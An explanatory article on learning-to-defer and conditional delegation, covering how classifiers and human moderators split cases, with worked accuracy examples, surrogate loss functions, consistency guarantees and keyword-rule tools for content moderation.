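# Conditional delegation and learned deferral: dividing decisions between machine-learning models and people

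## How cases are divided between a model and people

Organisations increasingly use machine-learning models for decisions that people used to make one at a time, such as whether a comment breaks a forum's rules or whether a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. A model may handle ordinary cases well and still fail on unusual ones. Its owners can let it decide the cases on which they trust it and have people decide the rest. Researchers call it *deferral* when a model hands a case to a person instead of deciding it.

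The division of cases can be learned from data or set by people. In *learning to defer*, engineers train a model on past human decisions so that it learns both to predict and to choose which cases to hand over to people. In *conditional delegation*, people specify before deployment the kinds of case in which a model's decision will take effect. An older line of research, which grew out of work on cockpit automation in the 1970s, concerns how people and machines should share work and whether the division should change during the work.

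### One moderation queue

Content moderation is a common use of the design. According to *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a model usually detects content that obviously breaks the rules, and ambiguous comments go to a person, who can draw on cultural context and common sense. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives Facebook as an example.

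In a queue of this kind, a classifier (a model that sorts items into categories) labels each comment "toxic" or "acceptable" and gives a score between 0 and 1 for its confidence in that label. The platform picks a *confidence threshold*, for example 0.9. If the score is at least 0.9, the label takes effect without anyone reading the comment; otherwise, a moderator decides. The comments the model decides are the *kept cases*, and those that go to people are the *deferred cases*, which some papers call the rejection set. *Coverage* is the share of all cases that the model keeps. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (Lai, Carton and colleagues, 2022) also uses the word for how much toxic content a set of rules catches.

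*A Causal Framework for Evaluating Deferring Systems* (2024) defines a deferring system as a predictor, a human, and a rule that assigns each case to one of them. A threshold on the model's confidence is one such rule. Raising it sends more comments to people and, if the scores are any good, leaves the model with fewer mistakes on the comments it keeps. Machine-learning researchers have long studied this step alone as *selective prediction*, in which a model withholds its prediction when it is likely to be wrong. Selective prediction assumes nothing about who takes the case next, so the threshold ignores whether the moderator would do any better. Learning to defer was developed largely to address this.

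TikTok removed about 104 million uploads in the European Union in the first half of 2026, and automated systems took down 94.1% of them without human review, according to Drecksler's *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (2026). TikTok had 3,738 moderators covering the region, down from 6,354 in October 2024. The 94.1% does not measure coverage, because it excludes every upload that the systems checked and left in place. Social Media Today reported that TikTok put the precision of its automated decisions at 97.6% for the preceding six months. Precision is the share of the system's removals that were correct. It is narrower than accuracy on kept cases, because a harmful video that the system missed does not lower it.

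### Advice on every case

Most research on people working with models concerns a different arrangement, in which the model advises and a person still makes each decision. For example, a radiologist might look at a model's reading of a scan before writing the diagnosis. Lai and colleagues consider this arrangement well suited to high-stakes decisions such as bail, where a judge has to rule on every case anyway. They consider it a poor fit for comment moderation, where each decision has limited consequences and the difficulty is the number of decisions.

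A moderator who needs 30 seconds per comment takes more than eight hours to review 1,000 comments. Advice from a model shortens that only if it makes each decision faster. If the model instead decides 800 of the comments itself, the moderator can review the remaining 200 in an hour and forty minutes. Those are probably the harder ones, but even at a minute each they take less than half the original time. The same reasoning applies at TikTok's size. If its EU moderators had shared all 104 million removals equally, each would have handled about 27,800 in six months, in addition to the posts they reviewed and left up.

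Volume is only one reason to divide cases between a model and people. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier findings that people rely too heavily on a model's second opinion when it is wrong, and that a person and a model together rarely outperform the better of the two working alone. When each case goes to either the model or a person, the person has no model opinion to rely on. The drawback is that no one routinely checks the cases the model decides, whereas a moderator advised by the model has the chance to overrule a bad label.

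Full automation would save still more time, but the model may make too many mistakes. Lai and colleagues ran a version of their toxicity model on a Reddit community, where it reported every comment it classed as toxic. The moderators asked them to shut it down because it flagged too many harmless comments.

### Accuracy of the team: a worked example

Take a queue of 1,000 comments. The model keeps 800 and gets 96% of them right. People get 85% of the other 200 right. The team's accuracy is the average of these two figures, weighted by the number of cases behind each:

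team accuracy = coverage × accuracy on kept cases + (1 − coverage) × accuracy on deferred cases

If the model keeps 80% of cases and gets 96% of them right, and people get 85% of the remaining cases right, the overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.96 + 0.2 × 0.85 = 0.938, or 93.8%. Researchers who build deferral systems usually minimise the corresponding error rate, which counts an error whenever the model keeps a case and is wrong, or defers and the person is wrong.

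Whether 93.8% is a good result depends on how accurate people and the model would each be alone. Suppose people would get 90.0% of the whole queue right and the model would get 89.2% right, because its accuracy on the 200 comments it defers would be only 62%.

| Who decides | Right among the 800 kept cases | Right among the 200 deferred cases | Right among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People alone | 730 (91.25%) | 170 (85%) | 900 (90.0%) |
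| Model alone | 768 (96%) | 124 (62%) | 892 (89.2%) |
| Model and people, divided | 768 (96%), by the model | 170 (85%), by people | 938 (93.8%) |

The team gets 38 more comments right than people alone, all from the kept cases, where the model outperforms people. It gets 46 more right than the model alone, all from the deferred cases.

These 38 comments are also the margin for error. To match people alone, the team needs 900 correct decisions. The model gets 768 right, so people must get 132 of their 200 cases right, or 66%. If dividing the queue caused people's accuracy on the deferred cases to fall from 85% to 66%, the team would lose its advantage over people alone. At 62%, it would do no better than the model alone. Each point of accuracy that people lose on the deferred cases lowers the team's accuracy by only a fifth of a point, so at 75% the team still scores 91.8%.

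The margin depends heavily on coverage. In the example it is 19 points (85 minus 66). If the model kept only half of the queue and had the same 4.75-point lead over people on those cases, a 4.75-point fall in people's accuracy on the deferred half would cancel the gain. But a model that keeps fewer cases can choose the ones where its lead is larger, so the margin would probably be wider than 4.75 points. Even if the margin disappears, the platform in the example saves 800 human decisions, and it may accept some loss of accuracy in exchange.

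A published result with similar proportions shows how small the gain in accuracy can be. Mozannar and Sontag tested several methods on small photographs in ten categories. One baseline compares the model's confidence with an estimate of the human's reliability. With this method, the model classified 79.48% of the images and got 96.09% of those right, and overall accuracy was 95.09%. The simulated human annotator averaged 95.22% without any model. The division therefore removed about four-fifths of the human work and barely changed accuracy. The annotator in this test was more accurate than the people in the example, so the model had less to add.

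Mozannar and Sontag simulated the annotator by drawing from labels that crowdworkers had already given to the images, so the annotator could not tire or lose interest. Most of the field does something similar. Mozannar and colleagues, for example, model the human as a "fixed predictor". The *fixed-human assumption* is that a person's accuracy on a case does not depend on the deferral system. In the worked example, this means assuming that the moderator's accuracy stays at 85% when the moderator no longer sees the easier 800 comments.

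Accuracy on deferred cases alone cannot test the assumption. In the example, people score 90.0% on the whole queue and 85% on the deferred part because the deferred comments are harder, not because their attention has changed. An experiment has to compare people's decisions on the same comments with and without the division.

The right decision on a comment is also sometimes in doubt. *The Gray Area* (2026), an analysis of 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities, found that moderators dispute one case in seven. At that rate, about 140 of the 1,000 comments would have no agreed answer. If many of these are among the 200 that the model defers, as is probably the case for ambiguous comments, part of the moderators' 15% error rate is disagreement with other moderators.

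### Losing touch with the work

The 85% could fall because of what human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call the *out-of-the-loop problem*. People who no longer do a task lose awareness of it and take over badly when the automation fails. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) reviews earlier work that found that higher degrees of automation improve routine performance and lower workload, but weaken people's awareness of the situation and their recovery from failures. The parallel with a moderation queue is loose, because an operator in a control room is supposed to watch the automation, whereas a moderator usually never sees the cases the model keeps and still decides comments all day, though from a narrower selection.

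One remedy is to change the division of work as the work proceeds. In *adaptive automation* the system makes the change in response to an event, a rise in the person's workload, or a drop in performance. In *adaptable automation* the person makes it. An adaptive moderation queue might lower its threshold when the backlog grows, so that the model decides more comments itself. An adaptable one would let the moderator lower the threshold. By contrast, a queue with one permanent threshold is an example of what Feigh, Dorneich and Hayes (2012), in *Toward a Characterization of Adaptive Systems*, call static function allocation, in which designers decide who does what when they build the system.

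### What "engagement" has meant

Whether people stay engaged is harder to establish than whether they are accurate, partly because experimenters have used the word for several things. In general it means the attention and effort that people put into their cases. The main measures are these:

- Accuracy on the cases that people decide.
- Time, either per case or for the whole task. More time may reflect care, but it may also reflect confusion or tiredness.
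- Logged actions, such as searches, clicks and changes of filter. Lai and colleagues recorded 13 types.
- Detection of automation errors, meaning whether people notice when the automation goes wrong and how well they recover. This measure only makes sense if people can see the automation's work.
- Self-report, usually ratings of mental demand, frustration, confidence or trust. Many studies use NASA-TLX, a standard workload questionnaire, or parts of it.

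These measures of engagement can disagree. In the experiment by Lai and colleagues, 240 crowdworkers wrote keyword rules for moderation, some with help from a model and some without. Those with a model took significantly more actions (p < 0.001), but the difference in time spent was only borderline significant (p = 0.074), and ratings of workload showed no significant difference. The action counts may overstate the effect, since the screen without a model had fewer controls to click.

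Self-reported workload is also hard to interpret because a low rating can mean that the system has relieved a person of tedious work, or that the person has too little to do. Johnson found that adaptive automation lowered workload ratings on average, but a few participants in the underlying studies reported boredom when the system handled most of the task. *Who Takes the Lead?* (2026) reports that aggregate and subjective measures can diverge from objective performance in evaluations of people working with AI systems. Of these measures, only accuracy on the deferred cases enters the team-accuracy formula. The others are useful mainly as early signs that this accuracy may soon change.

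### Who should draw the boundary

Researchers and designers hold three different views on this.

One view is that the model should learn which cases to leave to people. Its supporters argue that people are poor judges of when a model will do better than they will, and that records of past decisions can show this case by case. However, Nalisnick and colleagues prove that when a person relies on information the system cannot observe, the part of the system that assigns cases cannot become accurate enough to identify every case where the person is better.

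Another view is that people should define which cases the model decides. Lai and colleagues ask people to identify *trustworthy regions*, describable sets of inputs on which the model's decisions are reliable. In content moderation, one region might be all comments that contain a certain word. The model acts only inside these regions, and other cases can go to manual review or to a different model. Moderators keep control and can read how the regions are defined, but they must be able to recognise where the model is reliable. Reddit has begun to offer its volunteer moderators a related choice. In its Rules Hub, language models check posts against a community's rules, and moderators decide whether suspected violations are flagged for review or removed automatically (Android Authority, 2026).

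Researchers on adaptive automation argue that no fixed boundary is enough, whoever draws it, because people's performance changes. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes "leftover" allocation, in which machines take every function that can be automated and people receive the rest. A moderation queue with a confidence threshold comes close to this. Inagaki also objects to the more careful approach of giving people only the functions at which they surpass machines, because they may lose that advantage when they are tired after long hours or under time pressure. Designers therefore have to decide "who does what and when".

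Much of the disagreement is about whether the fixed-human assumption holds. If moderators keep getting 85% of the deferred comments right, a good fixed boundary is enough, and changing it during the day adds complexity for little benefit. If their accuracy falls towards 66%, a boundary fitted to their earlier decisions will send them comments that the model now judges more accurately.

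## Learning to defer: the model is trained to choose which cases to hand over

The best argument for letting an algorithm decide which cases go to people is mathematical. If a platform knew how likely its model and a moderator each were to judge a given comment correctly, it would make the fewest errors by giving each comment to whichever was more likely to be right. No set of hand-written rules based on the same information could do better. The platform knows neither probability, so researchers have tried to approximate this division by training on records of past decisions.

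### Deferring when confidence is low

The oldest method, the *reject option*, considers only the model. Mao (2025), in *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, traces it to two papers by C. K. Chow, from 1957 and 1970, on the trade-off between errors and rejections. An error has a loss of 1, and withholding a prediction always has a loss of c. If the model gives its most likely label probability p, predicting has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the model should predict only when p is at least 1 − c. With c = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

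Some later researchers fixed the share of cases to withhold instead of the penalty for withholding. Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, whose 2016 work Mao reviews, trained a separate function to decide when to withhold, and argued that a confidence threshold is usually suboptimal unless the classifier is the best possible one. These methods still assign the same penalty to every withheld case.

That is reasonable if a withheld case goes to, say, a laboratory test with a fixed price and a known error rate. It describes moderators badly, because they get some kinds of comment right far more often than others. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the model is 70% sure that a comment is toxic, so the system defers it. If moderators get comments of this kind right only 60% of the time, perhaps because they don't know the slang, deferring 100 of them causes ten extra errors and 100 unnecessary human decisions.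 The system can also keep comments it should defer. If the model is 92% sure about another kind of comment and moderators get that kind right 98% of the time, keeping 100 of them causes six extra errors. Moving the threshold cannot fix both mistakes, since the first requires a threshold of 0.7 or lower and the second requires one above 0.92.

The system needs an estimate of the person's accuracy as well as its own. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) credits Madras and colleagues with being the first to include the human's decisions in the cost function, in 2018, and with naming the approach "learning to defer".

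### The system loss and the optimal rule

For each past case, the learner has the input x (here, the text of a comment), the correct label y and the person's decision m. From these it learns two functions. The classifier h gives a label, h(x). The deferral rule r, which most papers call the *rejector*, equals 1 if the case goes to the person and 0 if the model keeps it. Mozannar and Sontag write the *system loss* as follows, where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise:

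L(h, r) = expected value of [ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

Only one of the two terms can count for each case, so the expected value is the team's error rate, which was 6.2% in the worked example of 1,000 comments.

The best rule follows from considering one input at a time. Suppose the model keeps the case. Its best choice is the most probable label, and its chance of error is 1 − p(x), where p(x) is the probability of that label given x. Suppose it defers. The chance of error is then 1 − q(x), where q(x) is the probability that the person's decision on x is right. Deferring is at least as good when 1 − q(x) is no larger than 1 − p(x), which gives the optimal rule:

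defer if q(x) ≥ p(x)

In the examples above, the model should keep the first comment (0.60 for the moderator, 0.70 for the model) and defer the second (0.98 against 0.92). Mozannar and Sontag's version gives ties to the person, but this choice does not affect the error rate. If a human decision has a cost c, such as the moderator's time, the system can subtract c from q(x) before comparing. The second comment still goes to the moderator at c = 0.05, but the model keeps it at c = 0.10.

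A person can beat even a perfect classifier under this rule, but only by using information that is not in x. A radiologist may know the patient's history, and a moderator may read the rest of the thread. But q(x) is an average over all the cases that look alike to the system, so if moderators get 80% of a certain kind of comment right by opening the thread, the system cannot separate the comments where the thread helps from those where it does not. Nalisnick and colleagues proved that this limit holds for any assignment rule of this kind. The rule is optimal among rules that use x, but a moderator who writes rules by hand could in principle do better by drawing on knowledge that x leaves out.

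### Why the system loss is hard to train on

Engineers usually train models by gradient descent, adjusting the parameters in small steps in whichever direction lowers the loss. The system loss is a count of errors, so it jumps when a decision flips. But a small change in the parameters usually flips no decision, so the loss stays flat and gradient descent has no slope to follow.

Learning to defer can be computationally hard whatever training method is used. Mozannar and colleagues studied the simplest version of the problem, with two labels, a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule, so that each function divides the inputs with a flat boundary. They proved that even when some such pair makes no errors, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee finding a pair with an error rate slightly below the 50% expected from random guessing. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational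 problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, linear programming can quickly find a linear classifier with no errors if one exists. The hardness result concerns the worst case, and real data may be easier. Mozannar and colleagues also wrote the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, which commercial software can solve exactly, though only for datasets of moderate size.

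An obvious shortcut is to train the classifier on its own, train a second model to predict whether the person will be right, and defer whenever the person's predicted chance of being right is higher than the classifier's. Raghu and colleagues proposed this in 2019. It gives the optimal rule when data are unlimited and the models can represent any function, but a simpler classifier wastes capacity on cases that the person will handle.

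Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a linear classifier. The person is always right on the larger group, whose classes no linear boundary can separate. A classifier trained on everything fails to separate the classes in either group, whereas one trained only on the smaller group, with the larger one deferred to the person, reaches the lowest possible error. In 200 simulated datasets like this, training the classifier and the rule together beat the shortcut by an average of 6.39 percentage points. The gain appeared only when training ignored the correct label on examples the person had got right; at the standard setting, the two methods tied.

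### A surrogate loss with a class for deferral

A *surrogate loss* is a smooth substitute that gradient descent can minimise, chosen so that minimising it also lowers the real loss. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats deferral as one more class. For comment moderation, the model has three outputs instead of two: "toxic", "acceptable" and "defer". It gives each a score, and the highest score determines what happens to the comment. During training, a softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the three. The loss for one comment is

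loss = −log p(correct label) − 1{m = y} × log p(defer)

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for training a classifier. The second term applies only if the person's recorded decision was right, and it falls as the model puts more weight on deferring.

Suppose two regular members of a forum trade friendly insults in a comment whose correct label is "acceptable". The model gives scores of 2.0 to "toxic", 1.0 to "acceptable" and 1.5 to "defer", which the softmax turns into 0.506, 0.186 and 0.307. If the moderator labelled the comment correctly, the loss is −log 0.186 − log 0.307 = 1.68 + 1.18 = 2.86. If the moderator called it toxic, the second term drops out and the loss is 1.68. The table shows the scores after one step of gradient descent with a step size of 1, which is larger than engineers would normally use but makes the effect visible.

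| | Toxic | Acceptable | Defer | What the model now does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores before the step | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.50 | Labels it toxic |
| After the step, if the moderator was right | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.89 | Defers |
| After the step, if the moderator was wrong | 1.49 | 1.81 | 1.19 | Labels it acceptable |

What the model learns from a comment therefore depends on whether the moderator judged it correctly. If the moderator was right, training raises the scores for both the correct label and "defer", and "defer" ends up higher in this example because it started higher. If the moderator was wrong, training raises only the score for the correct label, so the model becomes more likely to label such comments correctly itself.

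As the model trains on many similar comments, each label's output approaches that label's true probability divided by 1 + q(x), and the "defer" output approaches q(x) divided by 1 + q(x). For the comment that was toxic with probability 0.7 and that moderators got right 60% of the time, the outputs would be 0.4375 for "toxic", 0.1875 for "acceptable" and 0.375 for "defer", so the model would decide the case itself. If moderators got such comments right 80% of the time, the outputs would be 0.389, 0.167 and 0.444, and the model would defer. Because every output is divided by 1 + q(x), choosing the largest is the same as comparing q(x) with p(x).

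The method needs only one extra output and a different loss, so it adds almost no computation to training. In Mozannar and Sontag's test on small photographs, the team's accuracy was 96.29% with the surrogate loss and 95.09% with the shortcut. They had annotators' labels for only 5,000 images and trained another model to predict whether the annotator would have erred on 50,000 more. The model kept 51.67% of the images with the surrogate and 79.48% with the shortcut, so for every 1,000 images, the surrogate had people decide about 278 more and the team made 12 fewer errors. The version of the loss in this test included no penalty for using human time.

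### Consistency and its limits

A surrogate loss is *consistent* with the system loss if minimising it over all possible functions also minimises the system loss. Mozannar and Sontag proved that their surrogate is consistent. The surrogate of Madras and colleagues is not, and in Mozannar and Sontag's test on photographs, a model trained with a version of it learned never to defer. Consistency assumes that the data are unlimited, the model can represent any function and training finds the true minimum. Later losses address two kinds of problem that arise when these assumptions fail.

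One problem is that the softmax surrogate can give impossible probabilities. A platform may want to know how likely moderators are to be right on the comments it sends them, for instance to decide which comments need a second reviewer. The softmax surrogate estimates this probability, q(x), as the "defer" output divided by one minus that output. In the example above, 0.375 / 0.625 correctly gives 0.6. But the "defer" output can rise above one half, which pushes the estimate above 1. An output of 0.6 gives an estimate of 1.5, or a 150% chance of being right. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, found estimates above 1 on 39.4% of the test images in a simulation with an expert who was right 75% of the time on half of the categories and 20% of the time on the others.

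Their remedy replaces the single softmax with separate yes-or-no classifiers, one for each label and one that predicts whether the person will be right. That last classifier is trained directly on whether the person was right, and a logistic function keeps its estimate between 0 and 1. This *one-vs-all* loss is also consistent. Verma and Nalisnick measured calibration, meaning how closely the estimates match actual frequencies. If the system gives the person a 70% chance of being right on each of a set of cases, for example, the person should get about 70% of them right. The average gap was 3.01 percentage points for the one-vs-all loss and 7.58 for the softmax loss, even after they rounded softmax estimates above 1 down to 1. The one-vs-all loss had about the same accuracy or better. However, the model no longer gives probabilities over all the labels that add up to 1, and Verma and Nalisnick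 note that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

The other problem is that consistency applies only when the learner can choose among all functions, and real models cannot represent every function. Mozannar and colleagues tested the earlier methods on data in which a linear classifier and a linear deferral rule could together make no errors, and every method failed to find a good pair.

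The cause is visible in the formula for the softmax surrogate. Suppose the moderator was right about a comment and the model is almost certain to defer it, with outputs of 0.98 for "defer" and 0.01 for the correct label. The team will get the comment right, so the loss ought to be close to zero. It is 4.63, nearly all of it from the first term, which still penalises the model for not knowing the label. A model with limited capacity therefore spends some of it on comments that it is going to hand over. Mozannar and colleagues proposed a loss that adds the two outputs together before taking the logarithm:

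loss = −2 log [ p(correct label) + 1{m = y} × p(defer) ]

For the same comment this gives −2 log 0.99, or 0.02. If the moderator was right, the model can bring the loss close to zero either by learning the label or by deferring. If the moderator was wrong, it can lower the loss only by learning the label. Mozannar and colleagues proved that this loss is *realizable-consistent*: if the chosen type of model contains a pair with no errors, minimising the loss finds one. The proof requires that multiplying all of a model's scores by a constant gives another model of the same type, which holds for linear models and many neural networks. On simulated data where the lowest achievable error was about 7.5%, the exact program reached 11.2%, the new loss 17.8% and the best earlier method 21.4%.

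A classifier trained this way may be very poor on the comments it defers, because training did not require it to learn them. This does no harm while moderators decide those comments well, but it becomes a problem if a platform later lowers its threshold because moderators are overloaded or have become less accurate. The model would then decide the comments on which its training was weakest. Mozannar and colleagues can add a term that trains the classifier on every case, but then the guarantee no longer holds.

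They left open whether the new loss is also consistent in the ordinary sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024), in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, proved that it is consistent in this sense when the cost of deferring is the person's error rate. The proof does not extend to other costs, such as an added charge for a moderator's time. For those costs, they offered a variant that has both guarantees and uses the mean absolute error instead of the logarithm.

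Their experiments show how much the choice of loss matters on recorded human decisions. The table gives team accuracy, with coverage in brackets, on tweets labelled for hate speech, predictions of whether criminal defendants would reoffend (the COMPASS data) and the small photographs used by Mozannar and Sontag. Each figure is averaged over three runs.

| Loss | Hate speech | COMPASS | Photographs |
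|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a "defer" class | 91.60% (44.55%) | 66.33% (55.17%) | 96.27% (64.33%) |
| One-vs-all | 92.18% (58.56%) | 66.33% (53.33%) | 96.25% (67.88%) |
| Realizable surrogate | 91.83% (54.78%) | 66.00% (69.50%) | 96.63% (66.63%) |
| Another loss by Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024 (q = 0.7) | 92.20% (57.85%) | 66.17% (55.67%) | 96.80% (76.77%) |

The accuracies in each column differ by less than one percentage point, often within the variation between runs. Coverage differs far more, so the choice between these losses mainly affects how much work people get. On the tweets, the model trained with the softmax loss sends people about 55% of cases, compared with about 41% for the one-vs-all loss. Moderators would therefore read a third more tweets with the softmax loss, for slightly lower accuracy.

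Designers can also use Mozannar and colleagues' exact program to cap the share of deferred cases and to require equal error rates across demographic groups. Requiring equal error rates can be necessary because dividing cases may create more unfairness than either party shows alone. In one of Mozannar and Sontag's simulations, the classifier wrongly flagged tweets in African-American English more often than other tweets, by 22.6 percentage points. For the simulated person, the gap was 3 points. When the shortcut method divided the tweets between them, the gap rose to 44.9 points.

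### Several experts, fixed models and advice

A platform has many moderators, and some know a language or subject that others do not. Mao, Mohri and Zhong's 2023 work gives each expert a separate deferral class, so a system with two labels and three moderators has five outputs. Each expert has a cost, which can combine the chance of error with a fee for being consulted. The surrogate loss adds one term per expert, which gets more weight when that expert's cost on the case is lower.

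The guarantee here is a *consistency bound*, which is stronger than consistency because it covers imperfect training and a limited type of model. It limits how far the team's error can be above the best achievable error when the surrogate loss is ε above its minimum. For the softmax version, the limit is (number of experts + 1) × √(2ε), ignoring a correction term that is zero when the model can represent any function. With ε = 0.01, the team's error could be up to 28 percentage points above the best with one expert, and up to 85 points with five. Guaranteeing a gap of at most one point with one expert would need ε of about 0.0000125. The limit shrinks as training improves, but it is far too loose to predict the accuracy of a particular system.

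Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended realizable consistency to several experts. The logarithmic version of the loss, which works with one expert, does not meet the conditions of their proof when there are two or more, so they use other members of the same family. When the classifier already exists and only the deferral rule has to be learned, they prove all three kinds of guarantee for two experts, counting the classifier as one, but need further assumptions for more than two.

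Fixed classifiers are common because retraining a large model is expensive. In *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*, Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) restate Chow's rule for this setting, so that a case is deferred when the model's expected loss on it exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of consulting the expert. To learn the rule, they reweight the data so that the cases the model handles well count for more, and do the same for the expert. A case goes to the expert if its weight under the model's reweighting is low compared with its weight under the expert's. This gives a single score with a threshold, so an operator can change the share of deferred cases without retraining anything, for example to send moderators fewer comments on a busy day. Soen and colleagues report that the method's performance held up across different deferral rates, and that it held up better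 than that of common alternatives when they corrupted the data.

Other methods don't assume that an expert always works from the same information. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026), the system chooses both an expert and a source of advice for that expert, such as retrieved documents, before seeing what the source contains. Each source has a fee. The optimal policy finds the cheapest option for each expert, including no advice, and then picks the expert whose cheapest option costs least.

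Some systems choose both an expert and the advice that expert receives. Montreuil and colleagues show that a natural way of training them fails. Suppose expert 1 has an expected cost of 0.10 alone and 0.90 with advice, while expert 2 has an expected cost of 0.20 either way. The right choice is expert 1 without advice. If the training objective multiplies an exponential loss for choosing the expert by an exponential loss for choosing the advice, it compares the experts on twice the square root of the product of their two costs. This gives 0.60 for expert 1 and 0.40 for expert 2, so the system picks expert 2 because of the 0.90 cost of advice that expert 1 would never have used. Montreuil and colleagues propose a different loss with a consistency bound, and on a fact-checking benchmark the system trained with it had the lowest average loss at every advice fee they tried.

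The training method gives each expert each source of information and records the resulting error. This is straightforward when the experts are models, but a moderator who has already judged a comment cannot judge it afresh with new information. A platform would therefore need different moderators, or similar comments, for each source.

| Method | What its designers or others have proved | Conditions |
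|---|---|---|
| Softmax with a "defer" class (Mozannar and Sontag) | Consistent | Any function available to the learner; not realizable-consistent |
| One-vs-all (Verma and Nalisnick) | Consistent, with valid estimates of the person's accuracy | As above |
| Realizable surrogate (Mozannar and colleagues) | Finds a division with no errors if one exists; also consistent, as Mao, Mohri and Zhong showed in 2024 | Model type closed under scaling; for consistency, the cost of deferring is the person's error rate |
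| Several experts, 2023 (Mao and colleagues) | Consistency bound | Bounded costs; a base loss that has such a bound in ordinary classification |
| Several experts, 2025 (Mao and colleagues) | Finds a division with no errors if one exists; consistency bound for one member of the family when classifier and rule are trained together | Logarithmic loss excluded; extra assumptions for a fixed classifier with more than two experts |
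| Fixed classifier with a density ratio (Soen and colleagues) | Consistent | Exact result when the task loss counts errors |
| Expert and advice together (Montreuil and colleagues) | Consistency bound | Bounded losses; each expert responds to given information in a fixed way |

All of these methods learn from a finished set of records. In *online learning*, a system would instead update its rule as new decisions arrive, which would help if moderators or comments change over time. Mao lists online learning among the topics researchers have connected to selective classification, a problem that doesn't include human decisions. Updating is harder with a person in the system, because a deployed system collects human decisions only on the cases it defers. It learns nothing new about how moderators would do on the comments it keeps unless it also sends them some of those.

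### Where the human decisions come from

Each training record contains a human decision and a correct label, which must come from different sources. In Mozannar and colleagues' example of chest X-rays, the correct label might be the consensus of three or more radiologists, and the human decision might come from another radiologist who took no part in the consensus. Collecting both is expensive.

People usually make these decisions before the deferral system exists, with no model choosing which items they see. Training uses the decisions to estimate q(x), and the deferral rule treats the estimate as a property of the person and the case. Mozannar and colleagues define the human as a function from the information available to the human to a label. This function does not depend on the deferral rule. Under this fixed-human assumption, the person gives the same answer whether the model has deferred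 20% of the cases or all of them.

The assumption that an expert's accuracy on an input does not depend on the other inputs it receives is exactly right when the expert is a model with fixed parameters. Much of the recent work is partly about small models that pass difficult inputs to larger models of this kind. The papers use the word "expert" for both people and models, and the same theorems cover both.

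The derivation of the optimal rule treats each input separately, which is valid only if deferring one comment does not affect how well the moderator judges the others. Suppose the rule in the worked example defers ten more comments, on which moderators are five percentage points more accurate than the model. The expected gain is half a correct decision. But if the extra work, or the change in the mix of comments, lowers the moderators' accuracy on the original 200 by half a percentage point, the team loses one correct decision and ends up worse off. The best division would then depend on the whole set of deferred comments, and comparing q(x) with p(x) one comment at a time would no longer find it.

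A cap on the share of deferred cases limits people's workload, but it does not account for how their accuracy changes with that workload. Some newer methods model fatigue or overload. Experimenters have also begun to test whether people judge a case differently when they know a model deferred it, or when most of the cases they see have the same correct answer.

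## Conditional delegation: people write the rules for when a model may act

Learning to defer requires past examples with correct labels and recorded human decisions. A volunteer-run forum may have neither when it adopts a toxicity model, and the model's developer probably trained it on comments from other sites. But the forum's moderators know which words and topics cause trouble there. Conditional delegation lets them use this knowledge to write rules for when the model may act.

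### The case for rules written by people

Many moderators on Reddit already write rules for AutoModerator, a bot that deletes or reports every comment that meets certain conditions, such as containing a particular word. Jhaver and colleagues, cited by Lai and colleagues, interviewed 16 Reddit moderators in 2019 and found that AutoModerator made their work more efficient, but also created new work and lacked tools for checking how each rule performs. Keyword rules also make obvious mistakes, since a swear word can appear in a friendly comment. With conditional delegation, moderators can work much as they do now, but the system acts on a comment only if it contains the keyword and the model predicts that it is toxic.

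Rules also give moderators control before the model acts. A moderator who receives advice on every case can only react to each output. With a learned boundary, the moderator can change a threshold but will find it hard to explain why a particular comment went to the model. A list of words is easy to argue about and edit. A moderator who knows that the model mislabels a dialect can leave that dialect's words off the list. But moderators can also write their own prejudices into the list, a risk that Lai and colleagues acknowledge.

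The rules use only the model's labels, so they work with any model, including one that a forum rents from a company and cannot retrain. This matters most when the model was trained on comments from another site. Lai and colleagues trained theirs on 70,000 Wikipedia comments. Its F1 score, a combined measure of precision and *recall* (the share of toxic comments that the model finds), was about 0.8 on other Wikipedia comments and about 0.6 on Reddit comments. Even with a confidence threshold of 93%, its precision on Reddit was only 0.58, which means it flagged about two harmless comments for every three toxic ones.

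Rules can help only if the model is reliable on some groups of comments that people can describe. Lai and colleagues looked for such groups by calculating the model's precision on the comments containing each common word. On both sites, the ten best words gave higher precision than the model had overall, but this is a weak test because the ten best of many words would almost always beat the average. A comparison with plain keyword rules is more informative. For most of these words, reporting only the comments that the model called toxic was more precise than reporting every comment with the word, though the difference was much smaller on Reddit than on Wikipedia. Finding these words also required correct labels for every comment, which moderators would not have.

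### One rule, from search to report

Suppose a moderator considers the word "you". In the tool that Lai and colleagues built, the moderator searches for the word and gets a list of comments that contain it, each with the model's label. The tool also shows how many comments match and how many of those the model calls toxic. The moderator reads some of them. If the comments labelled toxic mostly are toxic, the moderator adds "you" to the list of rules. After deployment, the system handles new comments like this:

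- "You are an idiot" contains the word, and the model predicts "toxic". The system reports the comment, which means hiding it or sending it to a moderator, depending on the forum's policy.
- "Thank you for fixing the link" contains the word, but the model predicts "acceptable". Nothing happens.
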